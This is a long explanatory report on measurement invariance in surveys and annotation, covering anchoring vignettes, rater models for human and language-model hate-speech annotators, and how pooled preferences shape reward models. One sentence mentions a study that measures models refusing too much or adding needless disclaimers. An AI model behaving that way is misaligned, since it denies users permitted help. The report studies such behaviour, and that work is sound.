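Katharina Meitinger combined invariance tests with probes in a 2017 article on national identity. Earlier factor analyses of constructive patriotism and nationalism had not reached scalar invariance across countries. She tested the items again on newer international data and probed web respondents in several countries to find out why the intercepts differed. In her title, she calls invariance tests "necessary but insufficient". Combining the methods is sensible because the tests show which items need explaining and the probes supply candidate explanations.

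Probes have weaknesses too. Many people skip the box or type two words. Some who answered the closed question without much thought will invent an interpretation when asked for one. Two people can also describe a term in the same words and still apply it differently. A probe is more convincing when the interpretations it uncovers also predict the answers. In Jefferson's case, that would mean checking whether the people who define "conservative" as "devout" are the ones who go to church and vote Democratic.

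### Anchoring vignettes

Gary King and colleagues proposed a different tool in 2004. Respondents rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate a few vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Since everyone reads the same vignettes, differences in those ratings should come from how people use the scale. In the best-known example, Chinese respondents reported having more say in what their government does than Mexican respondents reported having in theirs. The order reversed when each person's self-rating was compared with that person's ratings of the vignettes.

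Suppose a survey on job satisfaction includes two vignettes. Anna is well paid but finds her work dull and is looking for another job. Ben earns less, likes most of his tasks and plans to stay. The researcher intends Ben to be the more satisfied. The recoded value is 1 if respondents rate themselves below Anna, 2 if level with her, 3 if between her and Ben, 4 if level with Ben and 5 if above him.

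| Respondent | Own job | Anna | Ben | Recoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| S | 5 | 6 | 2 | undetermined |

P gives a higher rating than Q, but P is less satisfied than Ben and Q is more satisfied than Ben, so the recoding places Q above P. The recoding uses only the order of each person's ratings, so it works even if one person uses the whole scale and another uses only the top half.

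The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the vignettes. Employees violate it if they rate strangers frankly but speak well of their own employer out of loyalty. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each vignette as describing the same level of the same construct. If "well paid" suggests a comfortable life in one country and bare security in another, respondents in the two countries will understand Anna's situation differently.

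The second assumption limits what vignettes can correct. Respondent S rates Anna far above Ben, perhaps because S takes job satisfaction to be about pay. S's own rating of 5 is below Anna's and above Ben's, so S would need the recoded values 1 and 5 at once, and the recoding cannot give S a single value. S's answers are still useful, because if many members of one group reverse the order, that is evidence that the group understands the item differently. Careless respondents also reverse the order, so a few reversals are not enough to show this.

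### Separating response style from meaning

A response style tends to affect a person's answers across topics, whereas a difference in meaning is tied to a particular word. Researchers can therefore measure style with questions unrelated to the construct. If people in group B choose the end points for satisfaction, food and public transport, they probably have an extreme style. If they do so only on the item about "loyalty" to the employer, researchers have reason to probe how they understand that word. Pairs of items with opposite wording help identify acquiescence, as in the European family-values data. Vignettes also help, because a group with a different style shifts or stretches its ratings of Anna and Ben, while a group that understands the item differently may rank them in a different order.

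These checks are harder to interpret when people adopt a response style because they don't understand the item. Arias and colleagues asked 548 people how well invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "ormourse", described them. A factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, but further analysis showed that the respondents fell into three classes rather than along a continuum. The classes resembled people who stay near the midpoint, people who disagree with everything and people who answer more or less at random.

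They reproduced the effect by simulating answers to ten items from 200 people in four such classes. A one-factor model again fitted, with a CFI of 1.000 by one estimation method and 0.970 by another. A model with four classes fitted better and put 98 per cent of the simulated people in the right class. The one-factor model fits because factor analysis depends on the correlations between items, and items correlate strongly if some people mark 1 on every item and others mark 3 on every item.

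A response style that appears on only one item may therefore mean that the people who show it don't understand the item. Their answers also depend on the options offered. Many Black respondents in 2012 could say they didn't know their ideology because the survey offered that option. Without it, many of them would presumably have marked the midpoint and looked like moderates.

### Can a test pass without shared meaning?

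Andrew Maul had shown before Arias and colleagues that respondents can produce a strong factor from nonsense. He took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the made-up word "gavagai". The answers had a clear structure and a reliability of 0.91, and they correlated at 0.41 with the original questionnaire. Items in placeholder Latin had a reliability of 0.96, as did items that had only a number in place of a statement.

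John Protzko turned this into a test of invariance. He randomly assigned 1,500 American adults to answer either five questions about the search for meaning in life or five parallel questions about "gavagai", a nonsense word, then analysed the two versions as if they were one scale given to two groups. Random assignment made the groups alike, so any failure of invariance would come from the questions. The nonsense version was reliable and invariant with the original. Protzko concluded that passing the test does not show that a scale measures the same thing in both groups.

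*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) examines the same design and reaches the opposite verdict, that the data "severely violated" invariance. A model of Protzko's data that also includes five questions about free will, identical for everyone, shows how both conclusions are possible:

| Constraint added | CFI | Rise in chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| None (configural) | 0.983 | |
| Equal loadings | 0.981 | 29.7 on 8 df |
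| Equal intercepts | 0.977 | 57.5 on 8 df |
| Equal residual variances | 0.922 | 679.6 on 10 df |

The scale passes the metric and scalar tests by the usual CFI limit of 0.01, although the chi-square test rejects both. The last step fails by every published rule because the residual variances differ so much between versions. For the first question, the residual variance is about 0.94 in the meaning-of-life version and 0.34 in the gavagai version. Five questions about a meaningless word are nearly the same question, so each respondent gives nearly the same answer to all of them, whereas real questions about life's meaning each have their own content.

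So the full definition of invariance, which includes equal residual variances, did detect the nonsense. But most researchers stop at the scalar step and judge it by CFI, so Protzko's warning applies to them. The detection also depended on how alike the nonsense items were, and two sensible readings of a questionnaire, such as those of refugees and farm workers, need not differ in that way. More generally, *Heterogeneous item populations across individuals* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2021) cites Michael Maraun and Moritz Heene's demonstration that equal parameters across populations do not imply equivalent factors, since two different factors can affect the items equally strongly.

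The gavagai questions may have measured something. About a third of Protzko's respondents guessed at a meaning, such as purpose, happiness, money or sexual pleasure. Arias and colleagues gave Maul's mindset questions to 610 people, of whom 81.3 per cent said they had assigned the word a meaning, and the factor structure of their answers was very different from that of the rest. Someone who read gavagai as "purpose" was answering almost the original questions. Protzko's experiment therefore mixes people who shared the intended meaning, people who substituted another, and people who had none. This complicates its use as a demonstration of pure nonsense, though an ordinary questionnaire may well draw a similar mixture of readers.

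The other four experiments in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* check whether invariance tests respond to a cause that the researchers introduced. In two of them, some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind figural matrices, a type of pattern puzzle used in intelligence tests. They then scored higher on matrices than their general level would predict, and invariance failed. In the last two, participants did exercises meant to change their beliefs about their own abilities, and invariance was attainable before the exercises but not after. These experiments are good evidence that invariance tests can detect a real change in what drives the answers. They do not show how often the tests miss a difference in meaning, which would require trying differences of many kinds and sizes.

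### Can a test fail although the construct is sound?

The political scientist Christian Welzel has argued for years that failed invariance tests disqualify useful measures. He and Ronald Inglehart used an index built from survey questions to compare how strongly people in different countries value self-expression. Other researchers found no invariance across countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that when he and Hermann Dülmer tried to test the index, there was so much non-invariance that the software could not find a solution. In a reply that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel objected to treating the coherence of the items as the main sign of a measure's quality, and gave more weight to the measure's links with outside variables that theory connects to it.

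Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) also argued, in *Non-Invariance*, that the tests can fail even when everyone understands the items the same way, because answer scales have ends. If nearly everyone in a country supports an idea, the answers pile up at the top of the scale, vary little and so correlate weakly with one another. In a country with divided opinions, the same items correlate strongly. The tests then fail because the countries differ in their averages, which is what makes a construct interesting.

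A small example shows that this can happen. Take two yes-or-no items for which the chance of agreeing follows the same curve everywhere:

chance of agreeing = 1 / (1 + e^−(latent value − difficulty))

The first item has a difficulty of 0 and the second a difficulty of 2. The average latent value is 0 in country A and 2 in country B, and most people are close to their country's average. For each country, the slope is how much the chance of agreeing rises per unit of the latent variable at the country's average. A linear factor model would treat this slope as the loading.

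| | First item: agree | Slope | Second item: agree | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 0.25 | 12% | 0.10 |
| Country B | 88% | 0.10 | 50% | 0.25 |

The first item appears to be the better indicator in A and the second in B. A metric test would fail in any large sample, even though the items are invariant, because two people with the same latent value have the same chance of agreeing wherever they live.

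Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer that researchers already have factor models for ordered categories. Such a model uses the curve instead of a straight line, and in the example it would find the same parameters in both countries. This seems right, but if 98 per cent of a country chooses the top option, the remaining 2 per cent provide little information about thresholds, and the test will have difficulty showing whether the thresholds are equal.

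Second, Welzel and colleagues regard their value index as formative, which means that the researcher defines the construct as a combination of its parts. In the models used so far, the latent variable produces the answers, so the items should correlate similarly everywhere. In a formative index, unequal correlations between items are not a defect. A cost-of-living index, for example, includes both rent and food prices whether or not they rise together. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and neglect the difficulty of validating such an index. Calling the index formative also does not ensure that its items mean the same thing in every country. If the word for "rent" covered heating in one country but not in another, the two cost-of-living figures would still not be comparable.

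The main disagreement is over outside evidence, such as correlations between country averages and national income. Meuleman and colleagues argue that using these correlations already assumes that the averages are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, make a similar objection, though they accept some of the criticism of relying on single statistical tools. Suppose four countries hold identical values, but a habit of agreeing adds 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points to their averages as national income falls in equal steps. The averages then correlate perfectly with income, entirely because of bias. Bias unrelated to income instead weakens a true correlation. If it varies as much between countries as the values do, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.57.

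In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2022), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert argue that non-invariance is an arithmetical artefact of groups having different averages on scales with ends, so the usual markers cannot establish that cultures understand an item differently. They direct this argument especially at the mainstream version of the factor tests. They are right to warn against that inference, because when one group is near the end of the scale, a failed straight-line model is weak evidence that the groups understand the item differently. But their argument does not explain all non-invariance. Answers piling up at one end do not seem to account for the pattern of gaps between subtests in the Dutch intelligence test for immigrant children, or for people in Jefferson's data placing Obama and Romney on the wrong sides of the scale.

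The personality psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner also questioned, in 2024, whether every cross-cultural comparison should have to pass an invariance test. They object partly on practical grounds, since the scale of factor scores changes with the data set, whereas an average on a 7-point scale keeps its units from one survey to the next. Researchers can reduce that problem by fixing some items' parameters at their earlier values, but this again requires items that have not changed. Their stronger objection is that a test can fail because of the shape of the scale, one badly translated item or a bias too small to matter, and discarding the whole comparison treats these alike. Correlations with outside measures are a poor replacement for the test, however, because a shared bias can produce them. When a test fails, it is better to put probes and vignettes to the people whose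 answers caused the failure.

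## Testing whether annotators apply a criterion in the same way

A survey measures the people who respond to it. When an annotator rates an AI model's answer for helpfulness, the rating is supposed to describe the answer, so the latent variable is a property of the answer. The annotator is part of the measuring instrument, as is the wording of the item.

Differences in how groups use a rating scale are easier to detect among annotators than among survey respondents, because two groups of annotators can rate the same outputs. A survey measures the respondents themselves, so when German and American averages differ, the lower one can come from that country's intercepts or from a real difference in attitude. If one group of annotators averages half a point lower than another on the same 500 answers, the answers can't be the reason, and no reference item is needed to establish that. The comparison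 still doesn't show which group's ratings are closer to what the developer wanted.

### The levels of invariance, applied to annotators

Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, make the new roles explicit by treating each text as a person and each annotator as an item. The model from the start of the report then becomes:

rating = intercept of annotator + loading of annotator × latent value of output + residual

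An annotator with a low intercept is severe. The loading is the annotator's discrimination, which is how much the rating changes when the output gets better. The levels of invariance carry over roughly as follows:

| Level | What it requires of annotators | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | They judge the same quality | One rates how informative an answer is, another how comforting |
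| Metric | Equal discrimination | One spreads the same answers from 2 to 6, another from 3 to 5 |
| Scalar | Equal severity | One gives every answer a point less than the others do |
| Strict | Equal residual variance | One is tired and answers less consistently |

Unequal severity alone does little harm, because an analyst with enough data can estimate and subtract it. This only works if each annotator's severity stays the same across items and content. When it varies with either, psychometricians call this differential rater functioning, the annotator's counterpart of differential item functioning.

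### What the data must contain

None of these tests work on a spreadsheet with one overall rating per output and no record of who gave it.

This test requires annotators to answer several items for each criterion. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a comment claiming that women don't need to be funny. Female annotators found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than male annotators did, but the two groups generally agreed that it was neither violent nor hate speech. A single yes-or-no question about hate speech would have missed the difference.

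Several annotators have to rate each output. Otherwise a low rating could come from a poor output or a severe annotator.

Shared outputs also have to link all the annotators. Suppose annotators P and Q rate outputs 1 to 50 and give an average of 5, while R and S rate outputs 51 to 100 and give an average of 4. Either the second batch is worse or R and S are more severe, and more ratings by each pair on its own batch would not show which. If R and S also rate ten outputs from the first batch, the analyst can compare all four annotators on those ten.

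Finally, the dataset must include an identifier for each annotator and any background variables the researcher wants to compare. Sachdeva and colleagues cite a review that found many machine-learning datasets lack information about who the annotators were.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus meets all four requirements. It contains 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 annotators rated on ten items: sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and hate speech itself. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe how they built it in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. Each annotator received 20 ordinary comments that three other people would also rate, and six from a small reference set that hundreds of people rated. This design linked all the annotators and comments in a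 single network, with any two at most six steps apart, and ensured that nobody saw only mild comments or only vicious ones.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Georg Rasch's model for tests, published in 1960, gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty. In the late 1980s John Michael Linacre extended it to tests that judges mark, by adding a term for the judge. Kennedy and colleagues applied this many-facet Rasch model to the corpus:

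log-odds = output score − item difficulty − annotator severity − category threshold

The log-odds on the left compare two neighbouring answers, such as "strongly agree" and "agree". A higher value means the annotator is more likely to choose the higher of the two. The category threshold allows some steps on the answer scale to be harder than others. All the terms are measured in the same unit, so an annotator who is one unit more severe has the same effect as an item that is one unit more difficult.

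Higher answers in the corpus always mean more hateful, so a "severe" annotator is one who requires more before calling a comment hateful, and so flags fewer comments.

For a yes-or-no item there is only one step, and its threshold can be set to 0. Kennedy and colleagues estimated a difficulty of about 0.6 for dehumanisation and 2.2 for violence. For a comment with a score of 1.6, the model predicts:

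| Item | Chance of "yes", severity 0 | Chance of "yes", severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanises the group (difficulty 0.6) | 73% | 50% |
| Calls for violence (difficulty 2.2) | 35% | 17% |

For the first cell, the log-odds are 1.6 − 0.6 − 0 = 1, which gives a probability of 73 per cent. One extra unit of severity divides the odds by about 2.7 on both items. If the second annotator answers enough items about enough comments that other people have also rated, the software can estimate this extra severity and remove it from the comments' scores.

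The model requires each annotator to interpret the items consistently, but it doesn't require annotators to agree. Kennedy and colleagues point out that two people who differ greatly in severity should give the same comment different ratings, and that high agreement can mean that everyone shares the same bias.

When a Rasch model doesn't fit the data, followers of Rasch keep the model and look for what is wrong with the items or the raters, whereas most statisticians would change the model. This is useful for diagnosis but risky when it leads to removing raters. Kennedy and colleagues fitted the model four times, each time after removing more low-quality raters. If quality means agreement with the model's predictions, a careless annotator and a careful one who reads an item differently can both look bad. Removing both improves the fit but discards some of the people a study of invariance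 is meant to find.

### Why one severity term cannot absorb a difference in meaning

Severity is a single number for each annotator, so the model predicts that two annotators differ by the same amount on every output. A difference in meaning breaks that pattern. Suppose two annotators mark answers as helpful or not. One goes by information and the other by emotional support:

| Output | Chance of "helpful", first annotator | Chance of "helpful", second annotator |
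|---|---|---|
| A list of facts | 88% | 12% |
| A kind, vague reply | 12% | 88% |

The two annotators say "helpful" equally often, so the model gives them the same severity. The two outputs receive the same mixture of ratings, so they get the same score. The model's best prediction is therefore 50 per cent in all four cells, which is wrong by 38 points in each. Raising the first annotator's severity would improve the prediction for the kind reply but worsen the one for the list of facts.

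If the researcher has already sorted the outputs into kinds, they can add an interaction term, which gives each annotator a separate adjustment for each kind. A large adjustment shows that the annotator's severity depends on the content. The researcher needs other evidence to tell whether the annotator is reading the criterion differently or judging the content differently.

If nobody knows which kinds of annotator matter, the researcher can test for a second latent variable. Cucco and colleagues had ten annotators label the same 3,000 Italian comments on immigration as racist or not. Their severity varied widely: one labelled 379 comments racist and another 1,575. The model estimated a discrimination and a threshold for each annotator, with the threshold representing severity. It also assigned each annotator to a latent dimension, and the number of dimensions was estimated from the data.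 Six annotators were assigned to one dimension and four to a second. The dimensions correlated at 0.60, so the two groups agreed about most comments but ranked a good many differently.

The clusters do not separate severe annotators from lenient ones. Annotators 7 and 8 belong to different clusters but had the same threshold, and their estimates imply that each labelled about half of the comments racist. By a rough calculation from the estimates, they would disagree on about 36 per cent of comments, compared with 24 per cent if they shared the same dimension. Correcting for severity could not remove the extra disagreement, because the two are equally severe.

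It is less clear what the clusters disagree about. The comments that divided them contained more political words than the others, which fits a dispute over where opinion ends and racism begins. But nobody asked the annotators what they took "racist" to mean, and ten people are too few to estimate how common each view is. The model also assigns each annotator to exactly one dimension, so it can't represent someone who uses both standards.

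Real annotators can also violate the assumption of equal discrimination. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026), the standard model treats all raters as equally consistent and all items as equally discriminating. The paper's version relaxes both assumptions and gives each rater a separate severity for each item. It can also let a rating depend on the output rated just before, and let discrimination change as raters learn or tire.

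Kennedy and colleagues avoided models in which discrimination varies between items, because the items' response curves then cross and their order of difficulty depends on the comment. If discrimination varied between annotators, their curves would cross too, like the employees' lines in the first worked example, and which of two annotators is more severe would depend on the output. This is a good reason to want equal discrimination, but it doesn't show that annotators have it. A researcher can fit the more flexible model as a check and keep the Rasch model for scoring if the slopes are similar. The check needs many ratings per annotator, and 26 comments each is not many.

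### Annotators and the groups that comments attack

Sachdeva and colleagues used the hate speech corpus to test whether annotators' severity depends on which group a comment attacks. They prefer the word "sensitivity" to "bias" because a comment has no true rating for an annotator to deviate from.

In their first test, they fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, holding the item difficulties constant. This gave two severities for each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds, and the difference between them shows which kind the annotator flags more readily. For the median Black annotator, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white annotator, the odds were practically the same (0.97 times as high).

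Only the difference between the groups of annotators is reliable, so the results don't show that white annotators are neutral. The model uses the comment's score minus the annotator's severity, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. If every annotator underrated the hatefulness of comments about Black people, the software would give those comments lower scores. White annotators were the larger group, and a majority's estimated lean will usually be near zero because the majority largely determines the comments' scores.

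Both Black and white annotators varied a great deal among themselves. The lean also differed with political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, though not with income or education. Race had the largest effect, but it probably doesn't explain the other differences, since being Black was only weakly correlated with being liberal, non-religious, female or queer in this sample.

In the second test, they kept one severity per annotator and added an interaction term for each kind of target. The results correlated at 0.77 with those of the first test. Most of the individual terms were not significantly different from zero, which is unsurprising because each annotator had rated only about six of these comments. So the data are good evidence about groups but poor evidence about any particular person, and a company that used these terms to decide which annotators to retrain or dismiss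 would often pick the wrong ones.

The third test replaced the individual terms with group-level ones, for eight racial identities of annotators and the same eight identities of targets. In most groups, annotators rated comments about their own group as more hateful than the rest of the model predicted. The evidence is strong for Black and white annotators (p < 0.001) and weaker for Asian and Middle Eastern annotators (p = 0.02), whose results would not be significant after correcting for testing eight groups. Latinx annotators showed no significant effect, although they rated many comments about Latinx people.

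Ordinary agreement statistics did not detect this. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about the same for Black annotators, white annotators and all annotators together.

### Nine language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, so it matters whether a model applies a criterion as people do. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the ten items from the hate speech corpus.

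They first built a scale from the models' ratings alone and compared it with the human one. The two scales ranked 5,990 comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. However, comments in this corpus range from friendly messages to calls for mass murder, so raters with quite different ideas of hate speech would still order most pairs of comments the same way. A correlation over the whole range is also weak evidence of agreement on any one item or target group.

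The two scales agreed less on the items than on the comments. Respect, insult and attack had similar spacing on both scales, but dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. This suggests that a comment had to be more extreme before the models endorsed those three items.

The models also used the answer options oddly. The thresholds between neighbouring options should rise, so that "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than "agree". On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were in no consistent order. Suppose an item has three options, and a comment is equally likely to get the lowest and the highest. With thresholds of −1 and 1, the probabilities of the three options are 21, 58 and 21 per cent. With the thresholds reversed, they are 42, 16 and 42 per cent, and the middle option is never the most likely for any comment,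 so the rater is in effect answering yes or no.

Despite this, the models agreed well with one another. On the violence item, their alpha was 0.758, higher than the human annotators' 0.697. The two results are compatible because raters who all skip the same options agree perfectly well. (The problem is not peculiar to machines. The corpus's creators had already reduced the genocide item to two options because human annotators misused the original five.)

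Sachdeva and Boudol compared the models' severity with people's by fixing the comment scores and item difficulties at the values estimated from human annotations. All nine models were less severe than the median human annotator, so they flagged comments more readily. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe and so closer to people (r = 0.52).

A single severity for each model, which would be easy to correct for, did not describe the models well. Of 90 adjustments, one for each model on each item, 30 were significant. About nine would be expected by chance at the 10 per cent level, the loosest used. All nine models applied the "hate speech" item more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most were stricter than predicted on dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

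Two of the comments with the largest gaps suggest a reason. One abused an immigrant for not speaking the language, and 65 per cent of people rated it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. The other described violence against disabled people. People and models both rated it violent, but 75 per cent of people also rated it genocidal, and only one of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol infer that models apply the severe items literally but apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group. This difference in meaning is plausible, but two comments chosen for their large gaps can only illustrate it.

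Some models' severity also depended on the prompt. When the items appeared in reverse order, with genocide first, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up a category fell by almost half. When the researchers asked about one item at a time, most models' severity barely changed, but MiniMax M2.5 became much more lenient. A correction worked out for one prompt may therefore be wrong for the same model with another prompt.

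Severity also varied with the target. The nine models and 14 target groups gave 126 adjustments, of which 82 were statistically significant. All the models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less ready to flag than expected, and the less capable models were more ready. The count of 82 shows that the pattern is not due to chance, but it doesn't measure how much the pattern matters, because even small adjustments can be significant with thousands of comments.

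These adjustments measure a model's disagreement with human annotators, who may be wrong. If people rate comments about their own group as more hateful, as in the 2022 study, and few of the annotators were Muslim, the human scores for comments about Muslims may be too low. A model with no bias would then appear to flag those comments too readily.

### When annotators choose between two outputs

In much preference data, annotators choose the better of two answers instead of rating each one. An annotator's severity doesn't affect this choice, because taking one unit off every answer leaves the difference between the two unchanged. Differences in how annotators interpret "better" still affect it, because someone who looks for information and someone who looks for support can choose different answers.

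Researchers can look for it by describing each answer with measured features and regressing the choices on them, separately for each group of annotators:

log-odds of choosing A over B = position effect + w1 × (facts in A − facts in B) + w2 × (sympathy in A − sympathy in B)

The position effect is a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first. The weights w1 and w2 show what the group rewards. Suppose A is one unit more factual than B, B is one unit more sympathetic than A, and position has no effect:

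| Group | Weight on facts | Weight on sympathy | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% |

Group 3's weights are half the size of group 1's, but the ratio between them is the same. Its members seem to care about the same things as group 1's but choose less consistently, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Group 2 has a different ratio, which random choices cannot explain. The factor-ratio test for loadings uses the same reasoning.

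To test whether the weights differ, the researcher compares the fit of a model with equal weights to that of a model with separate weights. The test is similar to the one for metric invariance, and the same caution about large samples applies.

Leaving a feature out of the model can cause more serious errors. Factual answers tend to be longer, so if the model omits length, a group that likes long answers will appear to value facts. The groups also need comparable pairs. If annotators write their own prompts, and one group asks about tax while the other asks about grief, their weights will differ even if everyone would judge the same pair the same way. Giving everyone some of the same pairs avoids this. The model can estimate a feature's weight only from pairs whose answers differ on that feature, so a dataset in which both answers are always polite can't show whether anyone values politeness.

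### Questionnaires for people, answered by language models

Researchers have also given language models personality questionnaires written for people. The model is then the respondent, so the usual tests of invariance apply directly. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use Meredith's definition to argue that a model's score cannot be interpreted as a person's would be until the questionnaire has passed such a test. They cite earlier work in which models' answers did not vary together as people's do. Similar averages are not enough to show invariance. Many questionnaires include reverse-worded items, so a model that gives the same answer to everything can score near the middle of the scale, where the human average usually lies too.

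*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) summarises further studies in which human questionnaires lost their factor structure when models answered them, although their reliability sometimes stayed high. To test whether the human constructs caused this, Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five reliable factors, but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated on average only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of their behaviour.

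This evidence bears only indirectly on replacing human annotators, because a model that describes itself badly might still rate other texts well. Contreras's data allow a more direct comparison, because three language models rated the same kinds of behaviour as the people did. Across the five factors, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.51. On verbosity, the models' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and the people's at 0.44. Much of this difference may be noise, rather than a sign that the models treat "verbose" as "long" and people don't, because the human averages rested on far fewer ratings and had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for that raises the human correlation to about 0.79.

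The result for responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, is harder to explain by noise. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with other language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, or about 0.26 after correcting for unreliability. The comparison rests on 25 models and one test that barely reached significance (p = 0.04). If it holds up, language models have a common idea of responsiveness that people only partly share, and adding more language models as judges would raise agreement without bringing the ratings closer to people's.

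## What happens when annotators who mean different things are pooled

Developers who train chat systems on human feedback usually put all annotators' choices into one dataset. They use it to train a reward model, which gives each output a single score, and then adjust the chat system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. If some annotators read "helpful" as informative and others as supportive, one score has to represent both judgments. Which judgment prevails depends on how many annotators of each kind the developer recruited, which outputs they compared, and how the developer prepared the labels.

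### From choices to a score

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance of choosing A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The log-odds of choosing A are the difference in scores. During training, the software looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

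The model assumes that one scale holds for everyone. If annotators choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. The formula has no term for who made the choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their disagreements as noise around a common truth. Differences in interpretation still affect such comparisons, even though differences in severity cancel out.

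Suppose annotators who read "helpful" as informative choose output X over output Y 80 per cent of the time, and those who read it as supportive choose X 10 per cent of the time. In a pool with 60 per cent of the first kind, X wins 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52 per cent of the comparisons.

| Share who read "helpful" as informative | X wins | Score of X minus score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
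| 60% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0% | 10% | −2.20 |

The order of the outputs reverses between the two middle rows only because the recruitment changed, even though nobody changed their judgment. A developer who sees 52 per cent may also conclude that annotators can hardly tell X from Y, when both groups have a clear preference.

The next stage of training can enlarge even a gap of 0.08. In the standard theory that Halpern and colleagues describe, the adjusted system's probability of giving an output is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favors high scores. If X and Y start out equally likely and β is 10, the 60/40 pool makes X 2.2 times as likely as Y, and the 50/50 pool makes Y 7.4 times as likely as X.

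Many developers also replace the annotators' labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training, so that 52 per cent and 95 per cent become the same label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement by training Bradley-Terry models on two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. The models favoured one output about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual label. This is probably because a real reward model has only a few labels per pair to learn from and has to estimate the score from the text, so it may not reproduce even the near-tie in the example.

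### The voting rule inside the score

With more than two outputs, the pooled score can contradict the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity, income or the criterion they had in mind. They proved that pooled learning with hidden context ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average chance of winning against the other outputs.

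Suppose 60 annotators rank three outputs X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with Y and 60 per cent with Z, for an average of 60 per cent. Y wins 40 per cent against X and 100 per cent against Z, for an average of 70 per cent. Z averages 20 per cent. Y therefore gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 annotators ranked X first.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives Y a score 0.31 above X, and X a score 1.24 above Z:

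| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong by 18 points, but the averages are right. The model predicts that Y beats X 58 per cent of the time and beats Z 82 per cent of the time, so Y's average win rate is 70 per cent, as in the data. The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each output's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. Raising an output's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the output with the highest observed average must also have the highest score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The proof assumes unlimited data, an even choice of pairs, and a reward model that can give any output any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

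Including Z makes Y beat X, even though nobody prefers Z to Y. Without Z, X would win by 60 to 40. Chat systems often produce several versions of the same answer, and if Y and Z are two wordings of one sympathetic reply, this paraphrasing helps determine which reading of "helpful" prevails. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-copies as a known weakness of the Borda count.

Using majority-vote labels, which looks like routine data cleaning, would reverse the result again. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on them amounts to the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each output wins. X wins two, Y one and Z none, so X ranks first.

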